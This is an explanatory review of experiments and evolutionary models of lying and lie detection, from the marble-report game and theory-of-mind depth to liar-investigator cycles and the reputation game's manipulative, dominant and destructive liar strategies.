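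The speaker has less reason to lie after a good draw. Suppose the listener never challenges an honest report. After drawing four red, the speaker gains by saying "seven" if the listener challenges that report less than 43% of the time. After drawing seven red, the speaker gains by saying "ten" only if the listener challenges that report less than 30% of the time.

In the first experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds, switching roles every round. Their opponent was a computer, but they thought it was another person. After a few practice rounds, they saw only the running scores every fifth round and were never told whether the computer had lied or challenged them, so they had little chance to learn how it played. The box contained 20%, 50% or 80% red marbles, and for about half of the students the speaker earned points for blue instead of red.

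### The recursive model and its rivals

Oey and colleagues' model of the listener uses Bayes' theorem:

P(draw | report) ∝ P(draw) × P(report | draw).

The first term on the right is how often the box produces that draw, and the second is how often a speaker with that draw would make that report. Suppose the listener thinks that speakers with fewer than seven red marbles say "seven" one time in ten, speakers with exactly seven always do, and speakers with more never do. A report of seven then has a credibility of 0.01 if 20% of the marbles are red, 0.59 if half are, and 0.94 if 80% are. The listener should challenge the report in the first two cases and accept it in the third.

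The speaker in the model predicts these challenges and favours the report with the best expected score. But the listener's judgement depends on what speakers do, so the reasoning can become circular. If listeners challenge sevens, liars switch to six, and listeners then challenge sixes. The model avoids this by having players assume that they face a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths, starting with listeners who challenge at random. The players also make mistakes, choosing better options more often but not always.

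Oey and colleagues compared this model with three simpler models of the speaker. In the first, everyone has the same dislike of big lies and adds a small amount to the truth. In the second, some people are always honest and the rest add a small amount. In the third, the speaker wants points but thinks the listener challenges at random, so the speaker should tell the biggest possible lie.

| | Lies more after a bad draw? | Changes the lie when the box changes? |
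|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds a little | No | No |
| Some people add a little | No | No |
| Speaker expects random challenges | Yes | No |
| Recursive model | Yes | Yes |
| Students | Yes | Yes |

### How lies and suspicion changed with the box

Each extra red marble that speakers drew lowered their odds of lying by about a quarter when they wanted red and raised them by about 16% when they wanted blue. The next table shows how the contents of the box affected the lies and the listeners' suspicions. The averages for lies are for speakers who had drawn five red marbles.

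| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, speaker wants red | Average lie, speaker wants blue | Report accepted most, speaker wants red | Report accepted most, speaker wants blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

When the box contained more red marbles, speakers reported more of them, and listeners were more willing to believe high reports. Listeners also allowed for the speaker's incentive. With a half-red box, a listener who ignored that incentive would have been most willing to accept a report of five red marbles. The student listeners were most willing to accept a report of about 3.6 when the speaker wanted red and 6.6 when the speaker wanted blue.

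These shifts are in the direction the recursive model predicts, but they are modest. Going from 20% to 80% red raises the average number of red marbles drawn from two to eight, while the report listeners accepted most rose by only about two. Some of the lies also make little sense. When the box was 20% red, speakers who wanted red and had drawn five red marbles reported 4.8 on average, which is worse for them than the truth. This may be partly because Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including slips, and took these averages from a line fitted to all the draws.

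The results also don't show that people go through the whole recursive calculation. A speaker who sticks to numbers the listener would find likely, without considering what the listener thinks of the speaker, might produce the same shifts. None of the three rivals was a speaker of this kind.

An earlier version of the game raised a similar problem. In *Designing good deception* (2019), Oey, Schachner and Vul compared the recursive model with an "oracle" model that was given the computer opponent's exact behavior. The two models' predictions were similar, and both fit the choices of 193 students better than a model with no theory of mind did. The students saw what the computer had done after each round, so they could have learned how it played instead of reasoning about what it would do.

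The researchers then removed this feedback and tested 71 more students. Listeners still adjusted their challenges to the share of red marbles in the box. They would challenge half the time at a report of 5.2 red marbles when the box was 20% red, 7.3 when it was half red and 8.8 when it was 80% red.

### Whose beliefs do liars use?

In all these experiments, both players saw the same box, so a speaker could have chosen a plausible lie by asking what they would believe themselves. To separate the two players' beliefs, Oey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 258 students in which the listener saw only the marbles behind a small window, while the speaker saw the whole box and knew what the window showed. For instance, the box might be 80% blue while the marbles in the window were 80% red.

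Speakers fitted their lies to what the listener could see through the window, which explained about 12% of the variation in the lies, compared with 0.3% for what was really in the box. Speakers also lied more often when the window made red marbles look common. This tailoring is the best evidence in the study that people use a model of the listener.

When asked what the listener believed, speakers gave answers biased towards what they themselves knew about the box. Listeners tended to mistakenly assume that the speaker saw the same mix of marbles as they did, which helped the liars.

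A speaker needs only level-1 reasoning for this kind of lie, because the lie depends on what the listener believes about the marbles. (Oey and colleagues describe both sides as at least level 2, but they number the levels differently.) The experiment doesn't establish the highest level people can reach. It may make people look more strategic than they usually are, because switching roles every round encourages players to think about the other side. The results are averages over many students, so they don't show how many reasoned this way.

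*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites experiments in which children who were better at lying also did better on stories that require reasoning about other people's minds. This is only a correlation, so a more general ability could explain both.

### How many steps ahead do people think?

*Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game* (2025), by Top, de Weerd and colleagues, uses a game that makes depth easier to measure. Two players see the numbers 1 to 24 in a circle and take turns as the signaller. In each round, the signaller announces a number, and then both players secretly choose one. The signaller does not have to choose the announced number. A player scores a point by choosing the number one step clockwise of the other player's.

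The players can cooperate easily. If the signaller announces 5 and plays it, the other player can choose 6 and score. They then swap roles, so somebody scores in every round. But a signaller who expects the other player to choose 6 can score by playing 7, and a suspicious opponent can respond with 8. The distance between a player's choice and the signal therefore suggests how deeply that player is reasoning.

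| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller, after announcing 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Other player | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The 21 students in the experiment played 20 rounds against each of two other students and 20 against a computer. Signallers kept their word in only 26% of rounds against people and 30% against the computer. When two students played each other, one of them always made an uncooperative move within the first three rounds. Players scored about 15% as often as they would have with full cooperation.

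The students' choices clustered at the numbers in the table, and the clusters got smaller as the level rose. Few students seemed to go beyond level 2. Students also took longer over choices further ahead of the signal, which fits the idea that these choices took more reasoning. In simulations of similar games, reasoning at level 3 added little advantage, so stopping at level 2 need not be much of a handicap. People's usual depth of reasoning is also not fixed. Top and colleagues mention earlier work in which step-by-step training taught adults to use level-2 reasoning.

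The high rate of broken signals probably overstates how much people like to deceive. Cooperation earned more points but no more money, because every student received a flat €10. In questionnaires, 18 of the 21 students described the game in competitive terms, and only three acknowledged that both players could gain by cooperating. Once both players expect the signal to be false, it no longer deceives anyone, as in a babbling equilibrium. Top and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate deception from open competition. Their sample was also small, and a bug affected 59 of the computer's 400 moves.

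### Reading faces and reading incentives

The marble game's listeners look much more capable than people do in most research on lie detection. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis (2006) found that people were right about 54% of the time when judging whether others were lying, compared with 50% for guessing. Experience didn't seem to help. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, the same analysis found that police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than novices, with both groups scoring between 53% and 55%.

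Bond and DePaulo found that people recognised 61% of honest statements but only 47% of lies. People therefore mistook 39% of honest statements for lies, and an accusation of lying had a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If a speaker's reputation is 0.5, such an accusation lowers the statement's credibility only to 0.45.

Classic experiments tested whether people could recognise lies from demeanour, such as facial expressions and pauses. These cues are weak and unreliable, though people rely on them heavily. In the marble game, the listener cannot see the speaker's face but knows what the speaker wants and how likely each claim is. When 20% of the marbles in the box are red, only about one draw in 1,300 contains exactly seven red marbles, so a report of seven is suspicious.

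The two kinds of experiment don't contradict each other, because people can be poor at reading demeanour and still reason sensibly about incentives and base rates. Listeners' suspicions in the marble game moved in the right direction, but this doesn't establish that they would be more than 54% accurate outside the game.

People may also neglect useful statistics that they have. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* compares people with a computer model that judged the same statements but didn't take into account how often each human judge lied. The model scored 1.44 on d′, a measure of how well a detector separates lies from honest statements, where zero means guessing. That is equivalent to about 76% accuracy if half the statements are lies and the detector favours neither answer. People did significantly worse, apparently because they used their own behaviour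 as a guide to other people's. Those who lied more were also more suspicious of others, although the reported 95% confidence interval for this link includes zero, which seems inconsistent with its p-value of 0.006.

### Trusting by default or staying alert

According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people detect lies poorly because they assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. The accuracy rates of 61% for honest statements and 47% for lies support this, because they mean that people believed most of the honest statements but also more than half of the lies. Levine's other main evidence is that lies are uncommon. In surveys by Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), a few prolific liars told many of the reported lies.

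If lies are rare, trusting people is usually the right policy. If 5% of statements are lies, someone who trusted everyone would be right 95% of the time. Someone with the average hit and false-accusation rates from the meta-analysis would be right about 60% of the time, so by this measure the people in those experiments were too suspicious for ordinary life.

Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) put more weight on epistemic vigilance. They argue that people routinely monitor who is speaking and whether a claim fits what they already know, and that this makes it safe to trust others. The marble game provides strong evidence that people can do both, because its listeners responded to the speaker's incentive and to the plausibility of the claim with almost no feedback to learn from.

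However, the rules of the game made it obvious that the speaker could profit by lying, and Levine's theory would also predict that listeners would be suspicious in that situation. To distinguish between the two accounts, researchers would have to avoid alerting some listeners to the speaker's incentive and test whether they still noticed implausible claims.

Such an experiment would also need to measure what listeners believe, not only what they say. Oey and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, people who detect a lie may keep quiet to avoid conflict or to hide what they know. An unchallenged liar may therefore have fooled fewer people than it seems.

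## Does evolution produce a lasting race between liars and detectors?

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal to manipulate one another. This gives receivers a reason to get better at mind-reading, meaning predicting what the signaller will do, which in turn gives signallers a reason to manipulate more skilfully. Nautilus' *The Dark Side of Smart*, a popular article on contests between minds, compares these contests to trees growing taller to reach sunlight until they can't grow any further.

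A race between liars and detectors might stop in the same way, continue indefinitely, or cycle without either side improving. Researchers have found versions of all three outcomes in models where successful strategies spread through a population, whether animals inherit them or agents copy them from each other.

### Why cooperation rewards hidden cheats

Many animals, including people, help only those who help in return. This keeps out open cheats, but McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, argue that it also rewards cheats who hide what they are doing. In their model, helping costs the helper c and gives the partner a benefit b. There are three strategies:

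- Conditional cooperators try to help only others who help.
- Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Cooperators still help them by mistake in a share s of meetings.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay d to hide this. Cooperators fail to recognise them with probability q.

A deceiver gets help if the cooperator fails to recognise it or makes the usual mistake, which happens in a share q + s − qs of their meetings. When nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, the average payoffs are therefore

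cooperator: b − c

honest defector: bs

deceiver: b(q + s − qs) − d.

If q is fixed, deceivers either never spread or die out after replacing the cooperators they exploit. McNally and Jackson set b at 1.5, c at 0.5 and s at 0.2, so a cooperator earns 1 and an honest defector only 0.3. If d is 0.15 and q is 0.8, a deceiver earns 1.11, so deceivers spread until they have replaced the cooperators. With nobody left to exploit, hiding lowers the deceivers' payoff and gains them nothing, so honest defectors replace them. If q is 0.5 instead, a deceiver earns 0.75 and deceivers never spread.

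Deception can last if it gets easier to spot as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson think cooperators would learn from experience, so they also try setting q equal to the share of the population that isn't deceiving. In the example, the population then settles at about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers, who earn the same. Deceivers become more common when hiding is easier, reaching about 45% if d falls to 0.12. They also find that deceivers can become so common that honest defectors invade and cooperation collapses.

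The types coexist in the stable mixture, but they don't reach it through an arms race. Cooperators don't evolve better detection, because it is already built into the equation for q.

The model predicts more deception in species that cooperate in more ways. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, giving each species one point apiece for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. They compared these scores with researchers' reports of tactical deception. Assuming they used natural logarithms, the reported rate plus one was about 2.6 times as high with each extra point among free-ranging animals, and about twice as high when captive animals were included. The comparison allowed for how closely related the species were, how much researchers had studied them and the relative size of the neocortex, which had no significant effect of its own.

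However, nearly all the reports were anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson describe the comparison as initial support, not an authoritative test. People who watch a very cooperative species may also be more likely to interpret its behavior as a trick. And a correlation across living species can't show that cooperation came first.

### A race up the levels

McNally and Jackson's deceivers don't model anyone's mind. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* gives agents this ability in the Evolutionary Deception Game, where some agents deceive and others investigate deception, using different levels of theory of mind. Sarkadi finds a "dominance cycle" in which investigators must be one level above deceivers to dominate them.

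An extra level of reasoning is therefore worth different amounts to deceivers and investigators, because an investigator must reason at a higher level than the deceiver. The same was true in the fruit game, where a seller needed level 3 to see through a level-2 buyer.

Sarkadi treats the dominance cycle as an arms race, but a cycle can also return to where it began. Whether it escalates or returns may depend on how much reasoning reduces an agent's payoff, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each deception transfers 1 point from an investigator to the deceiver, unless the investigator reasons at a higher level. Each level of reasoning subtracts 0.3 points from the payoff of the agent using it, so level 2 subtracts 0.6. Both sides start at level 0 and take turns choosing their best reply.

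| Who moves | New level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 1 | Pay 0.3 to avoid losing 1 |
| Deceivers | 1 | Pay 0.3 to gain 1 |
| Investigators | 2 | Pay 0.6 to avoid losing 1 |
| Deceivers | 2 | Pay 0.6 to gain 1 |
| Investigators | 3 | Pay 0.9 to avoid losing 1 |
| Deceivers | 3 | Pay 0.9 to gain 1 |
| Investigators | 0 | Level 4 would cost 1.2, more than the loss |
| Deceivers | 0 | Level 0 is now enough to deceive |

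Levels then start rising again. They would keep rising forever if there were no penalty for moving up, and would not rise at all if the penalty for each level were greater than 1.

Sarkadi also finds that social learning and population size affect which strategies dominate. Social learning is how strongly agents copy others who do better, so it probably determines how fast one side reacts when the other moves up a level. In a small population, a strategy can die out by chance before conditions favour it.

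Deterrence also depends on what agents want. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) says that in the 2023 game, a shallower agent can deter a deeper deceiver if agents care only about their own payoffs, but deception becomes the best strategy if they want to do better than others. For example, the defence in *ℵ-IPOMDP* threatens to refuse every later offer, which hurts both players, so it might not deter a deceiver who only wanted to stay ahead of its victim.

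Some evidence also suggests that depth of reasoning does not keep rising. Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, contrasts Sarkadi's arms race with the paranoia of the deepest reasoners in his own simulations. That paranoia would be a disadvantage of deeper reasoning even if it required no extra computation. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) likewise finds that limited reasoning can thrive under natural selection. Its agents play the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the possible gains grow. Limited reasoners did well as long as agents sometimes made reasoning mistakes and waiting offered large enough gains. The game involves no lies, so the result bears on depth of reasoning and not directly on deception.

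### When deception isn't worth its cost

In the working-paper version of *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) model the evolution of both what individuals want and how clever they are. Each extra level of cleverness carries a fitness penalty. When two individuals of different levels meet, the cleverer one sees exactly what the other wants and can make the other believe anything about what the cleverer one will do. Individuals at the same level see what each other wants and can't deceive each other.

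Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games, a population can be stable only if every pair plays efficiently, meaning that the pair's total payoff is as high as possible. This holds even though their assumptions seem to strongly favor deceivers.

The proof uses an idea called the secret handshake. Suppose the cleverest individuals treat one another badly. An equally clever mutant could behave exactly as they do towards non-mutants but cooperate with other mutants. It could recognise them because equally clever individuals see each other's preferences. The mutants would earn more and spread, so the original population wasn't stable.

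The theorem doesn't guarantee that a stable population exists. If efficient play is in each individual's interest, the population can settle with everyone at the lowest level, since nobody gains by deceiving. Otherwise, the 2015 version has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin look only for resting points, so their analysis doesn't establish whether a population without one would cycle, escalate or do something else.

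In the published version, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let deception sometimes fail, so cooperation can survive even when players gain by cheating. In games where players can punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the smallest ratio, among the higher levels, of a level's cost to its probability of deceiving someone at the lowest level.

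Suppose that two cooperators earn 2 each and someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2.3, a gain of 0.3. A player with one extra level gives up 0.2 and deceives half of the time, which gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A player with two extra levels gives up 0.5 and deceives 90% of the time, which gives 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The effective cost is the smaller of these, 0.4, which exceeds the gain of 0.3, so cooperation is stable. A mutant with one extra level would give up 0.2 for an expected gain of 0.15. If its deceptions worked 80% of the time, its expected gain would be 0.24 and cooperation would no longer be stable.

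Better detection therefore protects cooperation here by making deception fail more often. It only has to catch enough lies that learning to deceive isn't worth the effort.

Rock–paper–scissors is an exception to the efficiency theorem because every outcome has the same total payoff. Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population for this game in which several levels of cleverness coexist. Cleverer players beat simpler ones, but being clever lowers their payoff by as much as they win. Nobody would gain by moving to another level, although an observer might mistake this for an arms race in progress.

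Heller and Mohlin's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that agents of equal ability can see each other's preferences. Without it, inefficient outcomes can also be stable, as the 2015 version shows. The second is that a single number measures both the ability to deceive and the ability to avoid being deceived. Anyone who improves at one skill therefore improves equally at the other, so liars as a group can never pull ahead of detectors.

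### Cycles in which nobody improves

Song and colleagues study a simpler contest, Deceiver's Game X, which Sarkadi and Lewis designed. It has three strategies. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest and don't check what they hear, and investigators are honest and check. Deceiving brings a benefit of 0.5, and investigating brings a loss of 0.25. Payoffs measure relative advantage, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

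Which strategy wins depends on the cost of deceiving. In the next table, each figure is the payoff to the agent named first.

| Cost of deceiving | Deceiver against truth-teller | Deceiver against investigator | Truth-teller against investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

Deceivers beat both other strategies when deceiving costs 0.1, and truth-tellers do when it costs 0.6. At 0.4, deceivers beat truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers beat investigators because they avoid the cost of checking. This loop exists only if deceiving costs more than investigating (0.25) but less than the benefit of a successful deception (0.5).

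Song and colleagues simulated 900 agents. Each agent repeatedly compared its payoff with another's and usually copied the other's strategy if that agent was doing better. At a cost of 0.4, the population cycled among the three strategies. From one cycle to the next, deceivers got no better at deceiving and investigators got no better at catching them.

Song and colleagues report that penalizing exposed deceivers doesn't stop the cycle, but their result is poor evidence about what real penalties would do. Their formula multiplies the deceiver's payoff against an investigator by (1 − ε), where ε is the penalty. At a deception cost of 0.4, that payoff is negative, so a penalty of 0.8 shrinks the deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.03.

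*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) reports a cycle that occurs without investigators. The population contains conditional cooperators, open defectors and deceitful defectors, who give up some of their payoff to pass as cooperators and are never detected. If cooperators recognise every open defector, they beat the open defectors by refusing to help them. Open defectors beat deceitful ones because they lose no payoff to hiding, and deceitful defectors beat cooperators if hiding reduces their payoff little enough.

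Strangely, making it more expensive to hide can produce more deceitful defectors. The payoffs show how this can happen. Two cooperators earn 1 each, while a deceitful defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.3 minus the cost of hiding, γ, and the cooperator loses 0.3. With other partners, cooperators and open defectors earn nothing except when a cooperator meets a deceitful defector, and deceitful defectors still pay γ. If C and X are the shares of cooperators and deceitful defectors in a population where everyone meets everyone, the average payoffs are

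open defector: 0

deceitful defector: 1.3C − γ

cooperator: C − 0.3X.

The three strategies do equally well when all these payoffs are zero, so C = γ/1.3 and X = C/0.3. Both shares rise as γ, the payoff lost by hiding, increases.

| Cost of hiding, γ | Cooperators | Deceitful defectors | Open defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.27 | 21% | 69% | 10% |

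When deceitful defectors lose more by hiding, they need more cooperators to exploit before they can do as well as open defectors. Cooperators that common would outdo everyone else unless there were also more deceitful defectors to hold them back. Both groups therefore grow as a share of the population, while open defectors become less common.

But this balance point isn't stable. If strategies grow in proportion to how far they beat the average, a small disturbance in such a population keeps growing. Szolnoki and Perc therefore placed agents on a square grid, where each plays only its four neighbours. The three strategies then replaced one another in waves that moved across the grid, and all three survived. The share of deceitful defectors again rose as hiding took more from their payoff, until the open defectors died out. Beyond that point it fell, and eventually only cooperators were left.

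Recognising more open defectors doesn't necessarily help cooperators either. With γ at 0.2, Szolnoki and Perc found that better recognition reduced open defection, but deceitful defectors replaced the open ones, so the share of cooperators barely changed. They did not test better lie detection, however, because cooperators in their model can never recognise deceitful defectors.

### Who pays the investigators?

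In Deceiver's Game X, investigators lose to truth-tellers because only investigators do the work of checking, while everyone else can also benefit from having few deceivers. A lasting defence against deception has to overcome this free-rider problem.

Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) study the problem in *The evolution of deception* using a public goods game in which the public good is shared knowledge. Each agent decides whether to contribute to a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally among all the agents. If four of five agents contribute 1 each and the pool triples to 12, everyone receives 2.4, so the contributors each gain 1.4 and the free-rider gains 2.4.

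Punishing free-riders can make it worthwhile to contribute. But deceivers in the model pretend to contribute, so punishers leave them alone. Only an interrogator can catch them. How much a deceiver loses by being caught depends on the mental effort of lying, how much the deceiver gives away and how skilled a communicator it is.

Cooperators pay a tax that the enforcers (punishers and interrogators) share. If ten cooperators pay 0.2 each and there are two enforcers, each enforcer receives 1. With four cooperators and eight enforcers, each enforcer receives 0.1. Enforcers therefore receive the most when they are rare, which helps keep them from dying out.

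Sarkadi and colleagues compared six versions of the game, each with a different set of strategies. They conclude that cooperation can recover if institutions investigate and punish both open defection and deception, case by case and without central control. However, the rules require cooperators to pay the tax that funds the investigators, so the model doesn't show that this funding would evolve.

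Song and colleagues tried a different solution. They added agents that never change their strategy, which they present as a simple model of AI systems sent to fight deception. Adding committed truth-tellers made matters worse because it gave deceivers a permanent supply of victims, but adding committed investigators made the other agents more truthful. The table shows how many committed agents produced the largest effect in each type of network, and how the rest of the population then behaved.

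| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Committed investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85% | 29% | 66% |
| A few agents have many links | 2% | 89% | 1% | 74% |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |

In both cases, adding more committed agents than this weakened the effect. The investigators in these simulations never make a mistake, which probably makes them look more effective than they would be in practice. An investigator that disbelieved honest statements as often as people do in lie-detection experiments would do serious harm to truth-tellers.

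### What decides between escalation, cycles and stability?

A penalty on thinking doesn't guarantee a stable outcome. In the invented race up the levels, the penalty only sends both sides back to the bottom, where deception is unpenalized and profitable, so the climb restarts. Cooperation is stable in Heller and Mohlin's model because even the least penalized way of deceiving loses more than it gains. To end a race, making the simplest lies unprofitable may matter more than penalizing the most sophisticated ones.

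A cycle also needs a supply of new liars and detectors. When Song and colleagues removed mutation, the random switching of strategies, the population usually cycled for a while before one strategy took over completely. Once investigators had disappeared, for example, they could not return when deceivers spread. A mutation rate of one in 100,000 was enough to keep the cycle going. In real populations, newcomers or people trying different strategies may have the same effect.

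Local contact can preserve strategies that would otherwise disappear. On Szolnoki and Perc's grid, cooperators survive alongside open defectors by forming clusters in which they mostly meet each other. The two can't coexist when everyone meets everyone. But the cycle in Deceiver's Game X also appears when all the agents are linked, so the network doesn't create it.

Most of these models give agents a short, fixed list of strategies, so they can show that conflict lasts but not that skills keep improving. The Evolutionary Deception Game comes closest to an arms race because its agents can differ in depth. A stronger test would let lying and detection evolve as separate skills, each with its own fitness penalty and no upper limit. Researchers could also study this with language-model agents that revise their own strategies, since nobody has to list those strategies in advance.

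## What happens to reputation and trust in a group with skilled liars?

A liar who will meet the same listeners again has a reason to tell the truth for now. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed a listener who doesn't know an adviser's motives and can judge them only by the adviser's record. Even an enemy can then gain by giving accurate and useful advice, because it makes later advice credible. At some point the enemy may gain more by using this reputation to make a lie believable.

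In an invented example, a listener chooses between two investments twice, first with $1 at stake and then with $5, and wins the stake if right or loses it if wrong. An adviser knows which investment will succeed each time. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the listener loses. The listener initially believes there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, and learns after each choice whether the advice was true.

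An enemy who lies at once gains $1, but the listener never trusts that adviser again. An enemy who tells the truth first loses $1, then gains $5 by lying, for a total of $4. Waiting earns more whenever the second stake is more than twice the first.

The listener is still right to trust the adviser, who has a 60% chance of being a friend. Over the two choices, the listener gains $6 by trusting a friend and loses $4 by trusting a patient enemy, for an average gain of $2 (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4). But true advice in the first round isn't evidence that the adviser is a friend, because an enemy would give it too.

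If the listener starts with a trust of only 0.3, enemies can't all wait until the second round to lie. If they all told the truth in the first round, honesty wouldn't improve an adviser's reputation, so trust would still be 0.3 and the listener would ignore the second piece of advice. In equilibrium, an enemy lies in the first round with probability 4/7. An adviser who tells the truth is then a friend with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough for the listener to follow the second piece of advice some of the time.

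### Three ways to build a reputation by lying

Listeners in the reputation game rarely find out whether a message was true, so a liar doesn't have to wait for one big chance to deceive them. Enßlin and colleagues designed three strategies that resemble the behaviour of Machiavellian, narcissistic and sociopathic people. Each builds on the clever liar, which always lies and judges messages better than most agents do, by adding rules about whom to talk to and what to talk about. The researchers gave each strategy to the least honest of three agents and ran the game 100 times.

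| Liar | Preferred listener | Preferred topic | Average reputation | Chance of a reputation above 0.95, compared with the clever liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever | Anyone | Anyone | 0.4 | – |
| Manipulative | The least reputed agent | The listener, whom it flatters | Highest of the four | Nearly 5 times |
| Dominant | The most reputed agent | Itself | 0.4 | 10 times |
| Destructive | The most reputed agent | Its enemies, whom it attacks | 0.45 | Does not get that high |

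The manipulative liar seeks out disreputable agents and wins their friendship with flattery, because they probably lie a lot and liars praise their friends. Friendship in the game depends on whose remarks are more favourable, and each agent has only two others to compare, so the flatterer nearly always ranks above the third agent. The two more honest agents therefore became lasting enemies of each other, and both came to overestimate their own honesty.

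The dominant liar relies on another agent's reputation. If it convinces the most reputed agent that it is honest, that agent will sincerely repeat the claim, so the next listener has no lie to detect. But this strategy is risky. In about half of the runs, opinions of the dominant liar settled early and it never gained a high reputation. In the other half, opinions were volatile, and it reached a top reputation in about a fifth of those runs. Overall, it succeeded in only about one run in ten, though that was still ten times as often as the clever liar.

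The destructive liar never blushes and rarely mentions itself. Its reputation slowly declined but was often still the best in the group, because it had ruined the others'. It also came to believe some of its own slander because its friends repeated it back.

Frequent lying did not by itself hurt the honest agents. When the ordinary liar was replaced by one that always lied but chose its listeners and topics at random, the other two agents' reputations rose by about as much as the liar's own. The ordinary liar did damage mainly by choosing whom to flatter, court or attack.

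Enßlin and colleagues wrote these strategies by hand, so the runs can't show whether agents that learned from experience would discover them. The gains were also smaller in groups of four and five, where the destructive liar had the highest average reputation, though manipulative and dominant liars still reached the very top more often. The added agents were honest only 31% and 35% of the time, so the larger groups were also more dishonest, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and dishonesty. Because the game is chaotic, a single run shows little about any strategy.

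### Why listeners disbelieve the most honest agent

In the 100 runs with an ordinary liar, the agent that was honest 97% of the time had an average reputation of about 0.65, lower than the average of about 0.7 for the agent that was honest 80% of the time. The first average combines two common outcomes, since the most honest agent's reputation was usually near either 0.93 or 0.33. Enßlin and colleagues call the lower outcome the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

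Listeners use agreement with their own opinions as a sign of honesty. Suppose Trofim's opinion of Lev is (6, 2), meaning six honest statements and two lies. Anna thinks Lev is a liar and honestly reports her own counts of (2, 6), which surprises Trofim by 3.8 nits. If his surprise scale is 1 and Anna's reputation with him is 0.5, he gives her message a credibility of 0.13. Pavel, who has the same reputation, tells Trofim the targeted lie (8, 2), and Trofim gives it a credibility of more than 0.99. Trofim concludes that Anna probably lied and that Pavel was almost certainly honest.

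Anna's next warning will be even less credible. If her reputation falls to 0.33, the same message has a credibility of only 0.07. If her reputation had started at 0.9, the credibility would have been 0.58, and she might have moved Trofim's opinion closer to hers, which would make her later messages less surprising. This feedback would explain why the most honest agent so often ends up with either a high or a low reputation.

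A liar in Anna's position could protect itself by telling Trofim what he already thinks. An honest agent has to say what it believes, so its statements differ from the group's whenever its beliefs do.

The problem became much more common when a dominant liar took control of the group. This liar talked mainly to the most honest agent and pulled its opinions away from everyone else's. The honest agent then sincerely reported beliefs that the others found implausible, and its reputation often fell below 0.05.

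An honest agent that has already lost its reputation can benefit from more confusion. When everyone's opinions fluctuate, listeners' surprise scales grow, so they tolerate both lies and unwelcome truths more readily.

### Do liars help one another?

When Enßlin and colleagues added one or two more dishonest agents, the dishonest agents' reputations tended to rise and fall together. This correlation was stronger when there were more dishonest agents. The researchers call this deception symbiosis and offer two explanations.

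Liars can help each other in two ways. First, they can become friends through praise. Honest agents tell a dishonest agent mostly unflattering things about itself, because the truth is unflattering, but another liar is freer to praise it, and it praises that liar in return when it lies. Second, they can confuse listeners. One agent's extreme claims enlarge the listeners' surprise scales, which makes other agents' lies harder to notice.

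The evidence for the second explanation is weak. Enßlin and colleagues measured confusion by how much opinions varied over time:

chaos = √(average of (opinion at a given moment − that opinion's average over the run)²).

In groups of three, agents that never told the truth had higher reputations in runs with more chaos. This correlation was not visible in groups of four or five, which were the only groups with several mostly dishonest agents. Friendship patterns were also less clear in these larger groups. A better test would change one liar's honesty while keeping everyone's friendships fixed, then check whether the other liars' reputations changed.

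### How a group settles on a wrong opinion

Agents in the reputation game try not to count the same evidence twice, but they can't trace a claim that comes back through someone else. Suppose Pavel's counts for Lev are (6, 2), and he reports them honestly to Trofim, who knows nothing about Lev. Trofim passes them on to Anna, and Anna repeats them to Pavel. If each listener believes the message, Pavel thinks Anna has eight observations of her own and revises his counts to (12, 4).

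Pavel's estimate of Lev's honesty barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.72, but its standard deviation falls from 0.14 to 0.10. He is now more certain, even though nobody has observed anything new. After enough of these echoes, real evidence hardly moves the group's opinion. Enßlin and colleagues describe this as the freezing of group opinions.

In one run, all three agents became confident that an agent who was honest 80% of the time was less honest than that. The agent itself came to agree, although it knew each time whether it was lying.

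Echoes can also mislead a liar about itself. One liar that flattered its listeners but sometimes told the truth built up a modestly inflated reputation, and came to believe it after hearing it so often from the others. From then on, its honest statements about itself no longer exposed it, because they repeated the inflated figure. These statements weren't lies by the definition used here, but they spread a false belief that its lies had started.

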